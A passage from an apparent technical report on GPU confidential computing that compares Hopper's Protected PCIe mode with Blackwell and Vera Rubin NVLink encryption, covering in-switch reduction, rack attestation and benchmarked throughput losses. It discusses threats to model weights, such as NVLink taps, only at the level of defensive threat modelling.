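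The mode also restricts software. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported only its own library, NCCL, for communication between GPUs, and allowed direct transfers between them only over NVLink. On an ordinary server, a program that can't copy directly between two GPUs may copy through host memory instead, but in Protected PCIe mode this fails, according to NVIDIA's operations guide. CUDA's usual method of sharing GPU memory between processes also fails, as does NVIDIA's standard sample program for measuring bandwidth between GPUs.

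The status display can mislead an operator. In Nertney's example, a server in Protected PCIe mode reports its confidential-computing state as "OFF" and shows "Protected PCIe" on a separate line. A script that checks only the first line would wrongly report that the GPUs have no protection. Someone who reads "Protected" on the second line might assume that the protection covers NVLink, a mistake that is more dangerous for model weights.

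### Whom Protected PCIe mode stops

The mode should stop a dishonest cloud administrator who has only software access. The hypervisor can't read the GPUs' protected memory, and a PCIe bus analyser would record ciphertext whenever the driver sends weights. Other customers can't reach the links, since the whole board belongs to one CVM.

Protected PCIe mode doesn't stop someone who can read the NVLink signals. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked whether a physical attack could compromise the data. The reply confirmed that it could, but listed three practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it are presumably harder to get than PCIe analysers. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to connect one. The modification might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the customer might notice.

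None of these obstacles is cryptographic, and a patient attacker could reduce each one. Hopper GPUs for these servers come on removable modules, so an interposer between a module and the board might let an attacker tap the links without cutting any wires, though building one for such fast signals would be hard. A customer who notices a slowdown or a few errors would more likely suspect a faulty part than a tap. Attestation wouldn't reveal a passive tap either.

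Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on eight 80 GB H100s using full sharding. The weights take up 60 GB at two bytes each. In every forward pass, each GPU receives the seven-eighths it doesn't hold, or 52.5 GB, and sends its own 7.5 GB to the others. A complete tap on one GPU's NVLink would capture the whole model, in plaintext, in a single pass. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections, so a tap on one of them would capture about 2.9 GB per pass if the traffic spreads evenly.

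A developer who uses only tensor parallelism would expose activations on these links instead of weights. But developers choose the splitting method in software, usually for speed. Anyone who relies on Protected PCIe mode to keep weights secret should check whether their training program sends weights over NVLink.

### How Blackwell changes the design

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, so transfers between GPUs don't have to go through a copy engine. NVIDIA says its eight-GPU B200 and B300 boards support confidential computing with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still uses a bounce buffer.

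| | Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell, multi-GPU confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the CVM | Eight | Up to eight |
| Data on NVLink | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Switches | In Protected PCIe mode and assigned to the CVM | Outside the CVM, with no confidential mode to set |
| Fabric Manager | Inside the CVM | On the host, in NVIDIA's instructions |
| What the CVM has to trust | GPUs and switches | GPUs |

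Fabric Manager no longer has to be inside the trust boundary. Nertney's guide installs it on the host, where a dishonest administrator could change the routes through the switches. On Hopper, this could send plaintext weights to the wrong place. On Blackwell, the administrator could still block traffic or send it to the wrong GPU, but that GPU shouldn't be able to decrypt it. The guide also allows Fabric Manager to run in a virtual machine used for maintenance.

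Encryption could in principle let several customers share one board, each with some of the GPUs, because they could use the same switches without reading each other's data. NVIDIA doesn't yet permit this in its Confidential Containers architecture, which, according to its list of supported platforms, requires the operator to put all the GPUs on a host into confidential mode and assign them to one virtual machine.

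### From announcement to working software

NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024 and marketed encrypted NVLink as a feature of the new chips. A customer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* cites a Blackwell brief that promised encrypted transfers between GPUs without a loss of performance. The software came much later. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM, so a CVM had no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. NVIDIA called this limit temporary.

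NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide still covered only the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe mode. Blackwell instructions were added to Nertney's deployment guide on 7 January 2026. The guide's April 2026 edition lists the B200 in a multi-GPU mode, and its revision history shows only terminology changes since January. The instructions also refer to 590-series driver packages, and a forum user reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with drivers from the same series. So official support probably arrived with that series around the turn of the year, almost two years after the announcement.

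The April guide lists no multi-GPU mode for the B300. By mid-2026, NVIDIA listed the B300 as well and had published a benchmark of it in confidential mode with driver 595.71.05. The benchmark used a model with 397 billion parameters at one byte each, or 397 GB. One B300 has 288 GB of memory, so the test must have used several GPUs.

A working system with NVLink enabled doesn't prove that the data on the wires is encrypted. The forum user mentioned "full NVLink encryption" but gave no measurements, and probably relied on the mode the driver reported. A direct test would require equipment that can record NVLink signals, which few customers have.

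### What NVIDIA hasn't explained

NVIDIA's white paper and benchmark article both mention NVLink encryption on Blackwell. Neither names the cipher or explains how the GPUs agree on keys, detect tampering or reject replayed data. When the customer in the forum thread asked for detailed documentation, the reply included none, and another participant later wrote that they couldn't find any publicly available.

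The cipher is probably AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA uses it "across all its ingress and egress paths", which would include NVLink. But that can't be true of every mode, because the same white paper says Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. The quote also comes from a passage about PCIe analysers, so it is weak evidence about NVLink.

Protection against tampering is even less certain. The forum reply mentions hardware that encrypts and decrypts, but not an authentication tag, which would let the receiver detect changes. Encryption alone would keep the weights secret from a passive tap, but an attacker who could alter the signals might still change gradients or weights without detection. AES-GCM adds a tag, which takes up bandwidth. That could be why the reply describes "(near) line speeds" instead of full speed, though a small loss of speed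 could also have other causes.

NVIDIA could distribute the keys in at least two ways. The driver in the CVM already has a protected session with every GPU, so it could choose the NVLink keys and send them to the GPUs. This would be simple, but an intruder who took over the CVM's operating system might be able to copy the keys and decrypt recorded traffic. The GPUs could instead agree on keys with each other, so that no key leaves the chips.

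Direct agreement is also difficult because each GPU would have to identify which of its neighbours belong to the same CVM. If a hostile host assigned six of the eight GPUs to a CVM and kept two, checking certificates wouldn't exclude those two, because they are also genuine NVIDIA chips with valid certificates. The CVM would have to give each GPU a list of permitted partners, or confirm afterwards which partners each GPU had accepted.

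Replay protection is also harder on NVLink than on a single PCIe channel. An attacker who resends an old message might make a GPU use gradients from an earlier training step. The usual defence is to count messages, but a Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink connections, and messages sent over different connections can arrive out of order. If the GPUs kept only one count for each pair, the receiving GPU would then reject valid data. NVIDIA would need a separate count for each connection or a sequence number in each message, along with a rule for connection resets. A mistake in that rule could expose data by repeating an IV.

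Researchers might learn some of this from NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, as Gu and colleagues did for Hopper's encrypted commands. The code could show whether the driver chooses NVLink keys and which settings it sends to the GPU. It probably can't show how the hardware builds its IVs or checks its tags, because those steps happen inside the chip.

### What UALink's published design allows

UALink, a rival to NVLink, is an open standard for connecting accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The consortium behind it includes AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. In April 2025, it published version 1.0 of the specification, which supports up to 1,024 accelerators and which anyone can download. UALink's security layer, UALinkSec, encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators and is meant to work with the CVMs of AMD, Arm and Intel.

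A cryptographer can look for flaws in a published design without owning the hardware, by checking which parts of a message stay readable, what the tag covers, and whether an IV could repeat after a reset. An engineer can build a second implementation from the design and use it to test whether a manufacturer's chip accepts a replayed or altered message. Someone who studies NVLink has to work out the protocol first, and may not be able to tell intended behaviour from a fault.

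The three IDE flaws disclosed in December 2025 were in the PCIe specification itself, so the warning reached every company that had built IDE into its chips, and PCI-SIG could revise the standard for all of them at once. If NVLink had a similar flaw in how it handles reordered messages, outsiders would have little chance of finding it by reading NVIDIA's documents.

Publishing a specification doesn't guarantee that anyone finds its flaws quickly, and those three flaws stayed undisclosed for about five years. Readers also can't tell from a specification whether a particular chip follows it. Secrecy has some value to NVIDIA's customers, since an attacker who wants to record NVLink traffic has to decode an undocumented protocol as well as build the tap.

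A large customer could ask NVIDIA for the design under a confidentiality agreement. The most useful details would be what the tag covers, how a GPU verifies its NVLink partners, how long each key lasts, and what happens to the message counters after a reset.

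## What changes at the switch and across a 72-GPU rack?

NVSwitch can do arithmetic as well as forward data. When several GPUs need the sum of their gradients, the switch can add the numbers in transit and send each GPU the total. This in-switch reduction saves a lot of NVLink traffic, but the switch has to read the numbers to add them. An operator must therefore either trust the switch with plaintext or give up the reduction. In a 72-GPU rack, the reduction saves more traffic but requires trusting more switches.

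### Four GPUs summing a gradient

Suppose GPUs A, B, C and D each hold a 4 GB gradient, and each needs the sum of all four. Without the switch's help, they can pass data around a ring. Each GPU divides its gradient into four 1 GB quarters. For one number in the first quarter, suppose the GPUs hold 3, 1, 4 and 2:

1. A sends 3 to B.
2. B adds its 1 and sends 4 to C.
3. C adds its 4 and sends 8 to D.
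4. D adds its 2 and has the total, 10.

The other quarters start at B, C and D at the same time, so every GPU sends 1 GB in each of three rounds and ends up with one finished quarter. Passing the finished quarters around takes another three rounds, so each GPU sends 6 GB in total.

With in-switch reduction, each GPU ideally sends its 4 GB to the switch once, instead of sending 6 GB. The switch computes 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10, does the same for every other number, and sends the 4 GB result to all four GPUs, so the GPUs do none of the adding.

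For *N* GPUs and a gradient of size *S*, each GPU sends 2*S*(*N* − 1)/*N* around the ring, compared with *S* through the switch. The table gives the results for a 4 GB gradient.

| GPUs | Sent per GPU, ring | Sent per GPU, in-switch | Saving | Rounds in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 GB | 4 GB | 33% | 6 |
| 8 | 7 GB | 4 GB | 43% | 14 |
| 72 | 7.9 GB | 4 GB | 49% | 142 |

These figures fit NVIDIA's claim that SHARP, its name for in-switch reduction, cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50 percent on Rubin. NVIDIA also claims that SHARP makes tensor-parallel work up to 20 percent faster. Tensor parallelism benefits most because it relies on frequent all-reduces. Verma and Drean point out that expert parallelism gains little because each GPU sends different data to different GPUs.

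The switch can also help with full sharding. When the GPUs gather a layer, each one can send its shard once, and the switch copies it to all the others. The switch then handles weights as well as gradients.

### Why the switch can't add ciphertext

AES-GCM encrypts data by XORing it with a keystream, so adding two ciphertexts doesn't produce an encryption of the sum. Suppose A sends 3 and B sends 5, or 0011 and 0101 in binary. If A's keystream is 1010 and B's is 0110, the switch receives 1001 and 0011, which are 9 and 3. It adds them and gets 12, or 1100. A receiver that XORs 1100 with both keystreams gets 0 instead of 8. The sum also has no valid authentication tag, because each sender computed its tag over its own ciphertext.

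A different cipher could let the switch add encrypted data. Each GPU would add its keystream to its data as a whole number, the switch would sum the ciphertexts, and the receivers would subtract the sum of the keystreams. Gradients are usually floating-point numbers, so the GPUs would first have to convert them to whole numbers. Each receiver would also have to generate every sender's keystream, so a 72-GPU rack would need 72 times as much AES work on the receiving side. The scheme would need a new kind of tag as well.

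Encrypted data is easier for the switch to copy than to add, because the switch can copy ciphertext without reading it. CUDA's multicast feature uses such copying: a program writes to one address, and the switch sends the data to several GPUs. But if each pair of GPUs has its own key, only one recipient can decrypt the data. A key shared by the whole group would fix this, though any GPU in the group could then forge messages from the others.

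### Trusting the switch or losing the reduction

NVIDIA chose to give up reduction in the switch when Blackwell runs in confidential mode. According to Verma and Drean, this mode disables multicast because the switch is outside the trust boundary, and the NCCL library falls back to passing encrypted data along a ring or tree. Some programs that relied on multicast need changes. NVIDIA modified SGLang, a program for running language models, to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to fix some of Blackwell's other overheads, but they call this one "more structural".

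NVIDIA could keep encrypted cables and in-switch reduction by encrypting each hop separately, as PCIe's link IDE does. The switch would decrypt what arrives, add it up and encrypt the result. That would stop someone who taps a cable, but the switch would have to be inside the trust boundary and have encryption engines for every port. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, 36 switch chips serve 72 GPUs, so each chip carries two GPUs' worth of traffic. At the 1,800 GB/s each way per GPU that NVIDIA announced in January, and 32 GB/s per engine, a chip would need about 113 engines to decrypt and 113 to encrypt. At the revised figure of 1,500 GB/s, it would need about 94 of each.

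Keeping the switch outside the boundary is safer for a developer worried about weight theft, because a compromised switch that handles plaintext exposes traffic from every GPU connected to it. If the traffic is spread evenly over 36 switch chips, each chip carries only about 3 percent of it, but a patient attacker could collect more over many training steps if the routes vary.

### Does Hopper keep the reduction?

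On Hopper, the switch is inside the trust boundary and receives plaintext, so encryption doesn't prevent it from adding the values it receives. Verma and Drean contrast this with Blackwell and give the loss of multicast as one reason Blackwell has more overhead with several GPUs. Their comparison implies that Hopper still has multicast in confidential mode. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list CUDA's multicast calls as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode.

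The two sources agree that Hopper's switch is trusted, but they seem to disagree about whether the software lets customers use multicast. There are at least three possible explanations. NVIDIA may have added support between the 580-series driver of August 2025 and the 595-series driver that Verma and Drean used. "Unsupported" may mean that NVIDIA doesn't test or guarantee the calls, even though NCCL can still make them. Or Verma and Drean may have inferred Hopper's behaviour from its trust boundary, since they publish no separate test of multicast on Hopper.

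The public evidence doesn't settle whether in-switch reduction works in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA's notes are the better guide to what it promises customers, so a buyer shouldn't count on the feature. An operator can check whether multicast is available by turning on NCCL's debug log and reading the startup messages.

### NVLink between trays and NVLink-C2C

In a rack, NVLink leaves the circuit board. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, and the backplane between them contains about 5,000 copper cables in four removable cartridges, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). That is roughly 70 cables per GPU. An intruder could try to tap these cables, so one argument for leaving NVLink in plaintext on Hopper, that there were no external cables to tap, does not hold in a rack.

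Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks also connect the processor to the GPU differently, using NVLink-C2C where an eight-GPU server uses PCIe. NVLink-C2C is coherent, so the processor and GPU can read each other's memory directly and programs can treat both memories as one pool. Weights cross this link when they move from processor memory to a GPU. If a developer keeps the optimizer's state in processor memory and updates the weights there, gradients cross to the processor and new weights cross back to the GPU at every training step.

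Software encryption would be far too slow for this link. Vera's version of the link carries 900 GB/s each way. At 4 GB/s per core, encrypting that would take 225 processor cores, and Vera has 88. A bounce buffer would also prevent the GPU from reading processor memory directly, and that direct access is the main reason for having a coherent link.

Hardware encryption adds overhead here too, because a coherent link often moves very small pieces of data. If every 64-byte piece had its own 12-byte tag, as in PCIe's IDE, the tags would add 19 percent to the traffic. Sharing one tag among eight pieces would reduce this to about 2 percent but add some delay.

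### What Grace Blackwell racks support now

Sources from before October 2026 conflict on whether Grace Blackwell racks support confidential computing. NVIDIA's January comparison of its Grace and Vera processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. By May, *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, advertised it for GB300 NVL72 racks, which use Grace. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips lacked support. The reply said that only the GB10, a smaller chip for desktop machines, lacked it.

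On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Jiemian News, 2026). Google Cloud extended its support to A4X Max, its service based on GB300 NVL72. The same day, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run their own software directly on an unshared rented server.

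Confidential Bare Metal probably explains the conflict. If Grace can't create CVMs, NVIDIA can still use the Blackwell GPUs' protections on a server whose operating system belongs to the developer. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA's list of platforms validated for Confidential Containers, which do need CVMs, still included no Grace Blackwell rack.

The bare-metal mode keeps out the owner of the infrastructure, but unlike with a CVM, the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted", according to NVIDIA. An AI developer that rents a rack this way is protected from the cloud company's staff, but its own administrators could copy the weights from the host.

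Protection against physical attacks on these racks is less certain. NVIDIA presented encryption of NVLink-C2C as part of Vera Rubin, which suggests that Grace Blackwell lacks it. If so, weights may cross the board between the Grace CPU and the GPU in plaintext. A buyer should ask about NVLink-C2C and Grace's memory separately from NVLink.

### What NVIDIA claims for Vera Rubin

NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. In its January 2026 account, NVIDIA lists four protections:

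- NVLink encryption for traffic between GPUs;
- NVLink-C2C encryption for traffic between a processor and its GPUs, and between processors;
- PCIe IDE for traffic to other devices;
- TDISP for admitting those devices.

The GPUs in this rack don't need PCIe to reach the processor, so IDE and TDISP presumably protect network cards and drives. The eight-GPU Rubin servers with Intel or AMD processors still need a PCIe path between processor and GPU. It is unclear from the January account whether that path will use TDISP or a bounce buffer.

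VentureBeat's claim that the rack "encrypts every bus" goes further than this list, which doesn't include the links to HBM or to the processors' own memory.

It is also unclear whether customers can turn on the rack-wide mode. Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), but that doesn't show which security mode they use. Jiemian News lists the eight-GPU Rubin servers among October's additions, but not the Vera Rubin rack. In early December, NVIDIA used the present tense to describe a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their interconnects, but didn't name a driver release. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink took almost two years to go from announcement to working software, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration.

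### Attesting a rack as one machine

Each compute tray has two processors and four GPUs and presumably runs its own operating system. A CVM can't span machines that run different operating systems, so a trusted rack would need at least 18 separate environments that verify one another. In June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA gave a talk on the company's "multi-node solution". Their abstract describes attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as a unified system.

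Checking that every chip is genuine doesn't prevent two attacks that Nertney and Gilson name, relay and substitution. In a relay attack, a compromised device forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's signed report. The usual defence is for the GPU to include the public half of its session key in the report. The compromised device can still forward the report, but without the private half it can't decrypt anything the verifier encrypts with the public half.

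An attacker might replace one of the rack's 72 GPUs with another genuine GPU that sits in a laboratory, where specialists could open its package and read its HBM. Its certificate would be valid and its firmware correct. To detect the swap, a verifier needs a list of the chips that belong in the rack and evidence that those chips are connected to each other. For example, each GPU could report which partners it shares NVLink keys with, and the verifier could check that all 72 lists agree. Nertney and Gilson include binding separate parts into one trusted system among the challenges they encountered, along with gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

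NVIDIA's maintenance features make attesting the switches harder. Technicians can replace a Rubin switch tray while the rack keeps running, and operators can update switch software without stopping a job. An attestation report signed at the start of a training run doesn't cover a tray inserted ten days later. If the switches handle only ciphertext, a malicious tray can at most drop, delay or misdirect data. If they handle plaintext, the rack has to attest a new tray before using it, and attest every switch again after an update.

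A strict policy will sometimes stop a run for a harmless reason, such as outdated firmware. Counting only GPUs, processors and switch chips, the rack has 144 parts to check. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing its check, about 13 percent of starts will fail. NVIDIA's attestation service can reuse cached results or work without an internet connection, which makes restarts easier, but a cached result may miss a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

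Larger systems will take more work to encrypt. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA plans a Rubin Ultra system that joins eight racks and 576 GPUs over NVLink, using both copper and optical connections. With one key per pair of GPUs, the number of keys would rise from 2,556 for 72 GPUs to 165,600.

### Does Rubin's switch see plaintext?

Only some of NVIDIA's public descriptions include the switches among the components to be verified. In January, NVIDIA wrote that customers could verify processors, GPUs and network cards, but did not mention switches. Its diagram of the trusted environment shows only the processors and GPUs. Leaving out the switches would fit Blackwell's design, in which the switch carries ciphertext. But Nertney and Gilson include NVSwitches in the system to be attested, which would be necessary if the switches handled plaintext. Including them could also be a precaution, since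 a faulty or malicious switch can disrupt a job even if it can't read the data.

NVIDIA promotes in-switch reduction and encrypted NVLink in the same January account but doesn't say whether they work together. A customer could find out without special equipment by turning on confidential mode across the rack and checking whether NCCL still uses in-switch reduction. If NCCL does, the switch almost certainly has access to plaintext, because it can't add values encrypted in the ordinary way. If NCCL doesn't, the switch is probably outside the trust boundary, although NVIDIA might have disabled the feature for another reason.

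As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of the rack-wide mode. Verma and Drean tested only eight-GPU servers, and Gu and colleagues tested Hopper. Now that cloud companies have Vera Rubin racks, outside researchers could at least check which features work, what the attestation reports cover and what the host can read. Confirming that the backplane carries ciphertext would require recording signals from its cables, and so far buyers have only NVIDIA's claim that it does.

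## How much throughput does encryption cost?

Published measurements of confidential mode range from no detectable loss to a loss of about half a server's throughput. Engineers measure this by running the same job with the mode on and off. But turning it on changes more than encryption. The driver stages transfers between processor and GPU, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, GPU commands take a different route, and some features stop working. On Blackwell, the GPUs also encrypt NVLink. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the cipher.

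Encryption hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on, a difference of 0.2 percent. This is expected because data in HBM stays unencrypted. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and GPU or between GPUs.

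### Training on eight GPUs

Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. They used a Hopper server with eight H200 GPUs and a Blackwell server with eight B300s, both with Intel TDX. They ran each mode once and took the median throughput, typically over 80 to 100 training steps after a warm-up. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA updates only a small set of added weights.

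Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two in-house models on eight B200s: a dense model, which uses all its weights for every piece of text, and a mixture-of-experts model. They reported the time per step. The table converts between step time and throughput because the percentage changes differ. For example, a job that takes 13 percent longer loses only 12 percent of its throughput.

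| Source | GPUs | Job | Throughput lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18% | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21% | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% | 42% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B dense model, 16-bit | 12% | 13% |
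| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B dense model, 8-bit | 19% | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 10% | 11% |

LoRA loses more throughput because it does less arithmetic in each step but still needs much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead of confidential mode takes up a larger share of the step time.

The H200 results suggest that NVLink encryption causes only a small part of the loss. The H200 is a Hopper GPU and sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, yet full fine-tuning still lost 18 percent of its throughput on the H200 server, compared with 21 percent on the Blackwell server. The two servers ran different models, so the difference of three percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of NVLink encryption.

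Asad and Grunseid disagree, attributing the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but their own figures make this doubtful. In a separate test on four GPUs, confidential mode lowered all-reduce bandwidth by 16 percent, so each all-reduce would take 19 percent longer. For slower all-reduces alone to lengthen a training step by 13 percent, all-reduces would have to take up about 70 percent of the step. Their table gives the bandwidth loss as 10 percent, which doesn't match the bandwidths beside it. With a 10 percent loss, even a step made up entirely of all-reduces would take only 11 percent longer. Slower commands and the loss of multicast probably explain part of the slowdown.

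The 8-bit result also needs caution. Engineers use 8-bit numbers to speed up training, but in this test, with confidential mode off, the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds and the 16-bit step took 13.95. This contradicts Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the larger 8-bit loss, which is that communication takes up more of a shorter step. A better-tuned 8-bit run might give a different result.

### Why inference results disagree

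In mid-2026, NVIDIA reported much smaller losses for inference (running a trained model). It tested Qwen 3.5 397B on B300 GPUs, with 4 to 256 requests at a time, each producing 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but it did not include this in its results table.

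Verma and Drean also measured inference and found much larger losses. They ran Kimi K2.6, another large model, on eight B300s using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The server lost 48 percent of its throughput with a single short request and 30 percent with 32 long requests. Both studies used B300s, Intel TDX and the same version of NVIDIA's driver, so none of these can explain the difference between their results.

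Most of the difference comes from software. After each token, the serving program copies the result back to the CPU. Normally it prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. NVIDIA tested a version of SGLang, another serving program, that was modified to hand the copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program can continue. Verma and Drean tested vLLM without such a change. When they tested programs that NVIDIA had adapted, the time per token rose by as little as 1 percent, so their results for adapted software largely agree with NVIDIA's.

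Asad and Grunseid saw the same effect on a single B200. Unmodified SGLang lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput when running an 8-billion-parameter model. A modified version running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent in a test with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Because the models differ, these results don't isolate the effect of the modifications.

Batch size, the number of requests or training examples that the GPU processes together, affects the two kinds of software differently. In Verma and Drean's tests, larger batches reduced the throughput loss because they spread the fixed overhead of each step over more tokens. With short prompts, NVIDIA measured a loss that rose from 2.0 percent at four requests to 7.5 percent at 128. Asad and Grunseid found a similar rise on eight B200s with modified SGLang, with no measurable loss at one to eight requests and a 5.4 percent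 loss at 64 and 128. The loss probably rises because the modifications remove most of the fixed overhead, and the remaining overhead depends on NVLink traffic, which takes up more of each step as the batch grows.

The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With 1,024-token prompts, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14 percent loss for 256-token answers but about 3 percent for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting slowdown over more tokens. NVIDIA tested only 1,024-token answers, so its range doesn't include jobs with shorter answers, which probably lose more.

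The measured slowdown from confidential mode can depend on which ordinary run is the baseline. Yin and Wang tested a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300 with and without the vLLM setting that overlaps the copy with the next step. Turning the setting off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second in confidential mode, but lowered it from 4,522 to 4,153 with confidential mode off. At 4,104 tokens per second, the confidential server was 1 percent slower than the ordinary server with the same setting and 9 percent slower than the ordinary server at its fastest.

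NVIDIA and Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, both sell confidential computing. NVIDIA benefits if the throughput loss looks small. Tinfoil also wants customers to find the technology usable, but it adapts software as part of its work, so it has a reason to stress how badly ordinary software performs. These conflicts of interest don't show that any figure is wrong, but they make independent tests more valuable.

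Independent results exist mainly for a single Hopper GPU, which has no NVLink traffic to encrypt. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 percent on H100s at ETH Zurich, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym, reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. Those gaps are percentages of the confidential throughput. As percentages of the ordinary throughput, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

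### Did NVIDIA's baseline hide the loss of multicast?

NVIDIA ran its baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option. Symmetric memory places a buffer at the same virtual address on every GPU, which lets the NCCL library use faster communication routines. NVIDIA says this can make the exchange of small and medium messages up to 2.5 times as fast on eight-GPU servers. According to NVIDIA, some of these routines use the switch's multicast hardware. Blackwell can't use multicast in confidential mode because the switch is outside the trust boundary.

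Leaving out the option may therefore have slowed the baseline and made the loss look smaller. Suppose the GPUs spend 10 percent of each step exchanging small messages. If symmetric memory made those exchanges 2.5 times as fast, they would take 4 percent of the original step time, and the step would be 6 percent shorter. A confidential server with 5 percent less throughput than the slower baseline would have about 11 percent less than the faster one.

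Omitting the option also has an innocent explanation. NVIDIA says it held all other variables constant, and an option that doesn't fully work in confidential mode would have made the two runs less alike.

The baseline may still have used multicast in another way. SGLang can combine an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it, and the usual version of this routine needs multicast. NVIDIA's modifications add a version that doesn't. If the baseline used the multicast version, the published loss already includes part of the slowdown from losing multicast. NVIDIA doesn't say which version the baseline used, how many GPUs it ran on or how it divided the model among them.

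The published results therefore can't show how much of the slowdown they leave out. Another run with confidential mode off and symmetric memory on would show how the confidential server compares with a faster ordinary one. The difference could be large for models that rely on tensor parallelism, because multicast can make an all-reduce up to three times as fast, according to NVIDIA.

### Transfers between processor and GPU

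Programs normally speed up transfers to the GPU by using pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in one place so that the GPU can read it directly. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 GB/s from pinned memory with confidential mode off and only 4 to 11 GB/s with it on. Transfers from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. Pinning memory therefore makes transfers slower in confidential mode. Verma and Drean don't know why, but they suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimized the pinned route for confidential mode.

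At these speeds, sending 1 TB of weights through one GPU's link takes:

- 1,000 GB / 55.7 GB/s = 18 seconds from pinned memory with confidential mode off
- 1,000 GB / 15 GB/s = 67 seconds from ordinary memory with confidential mode on
- 1,000 GB / 4 GB/s = 250 seconds from pinned memory with confidential mode on, at the slowest rate

A B300 can't hold 1 TB, so the data would be split across several GPUs. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth over their own links, and the processor could keep up, the times would be about 2, 8 and 31 seconds. Even four minutes of loading hardly matters at the start of a training run that lasts weeks.

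The slow link matters more if data crosses it in every training step. Suppose eight GPUs train a 70-billion-parameter model and keep the optimizer's state in host memory to save HBM. At two bytes per parameter, each GPU sends 17.5 GB of gradients to the host and gets 17.5 GB of new weights back. Each transfer takes about 0.3 seconds at 55.7 GB/s but 1.6 seconds at 11 GB/s. If the transfers run one after the other, the slower speed adds about 2.6 seconds to every step.

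Software encryption explains only part of the slowdown. When Yin and Wang turned off the processor's AES instructions, the total transfer rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the processor does the encrypting. But turning off just the fastest versions of those instructions lowered the rate by only 3.4 percent, so the cipher's speed wasn't the main limit in that test.

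The driver's handling of transfers is a larger obstacle. In Yin and Wang's tests, one CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU) sent data to a B300 at 11.3 GB/s, while several processes together reached 34.2 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid found that adding threads within one context didn't help, because only about one processor core encrypted data for each GPU at a time. That core could encrypt 13.9 GB/s, while transfers ran at about 10 GB/s. The driver doesn't use the processor's many other cores for the same context.

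Asad and Grunseid's figure of 13.9 GB/s for one core is more than three times the 4 GB/s used in the earlier estimates. At that rate, encrypting enough data to fill a link in one direction would take five cores instead of 16 for PCIe 5.0, and 65 instead of 225 for NVLink on Blackwell.

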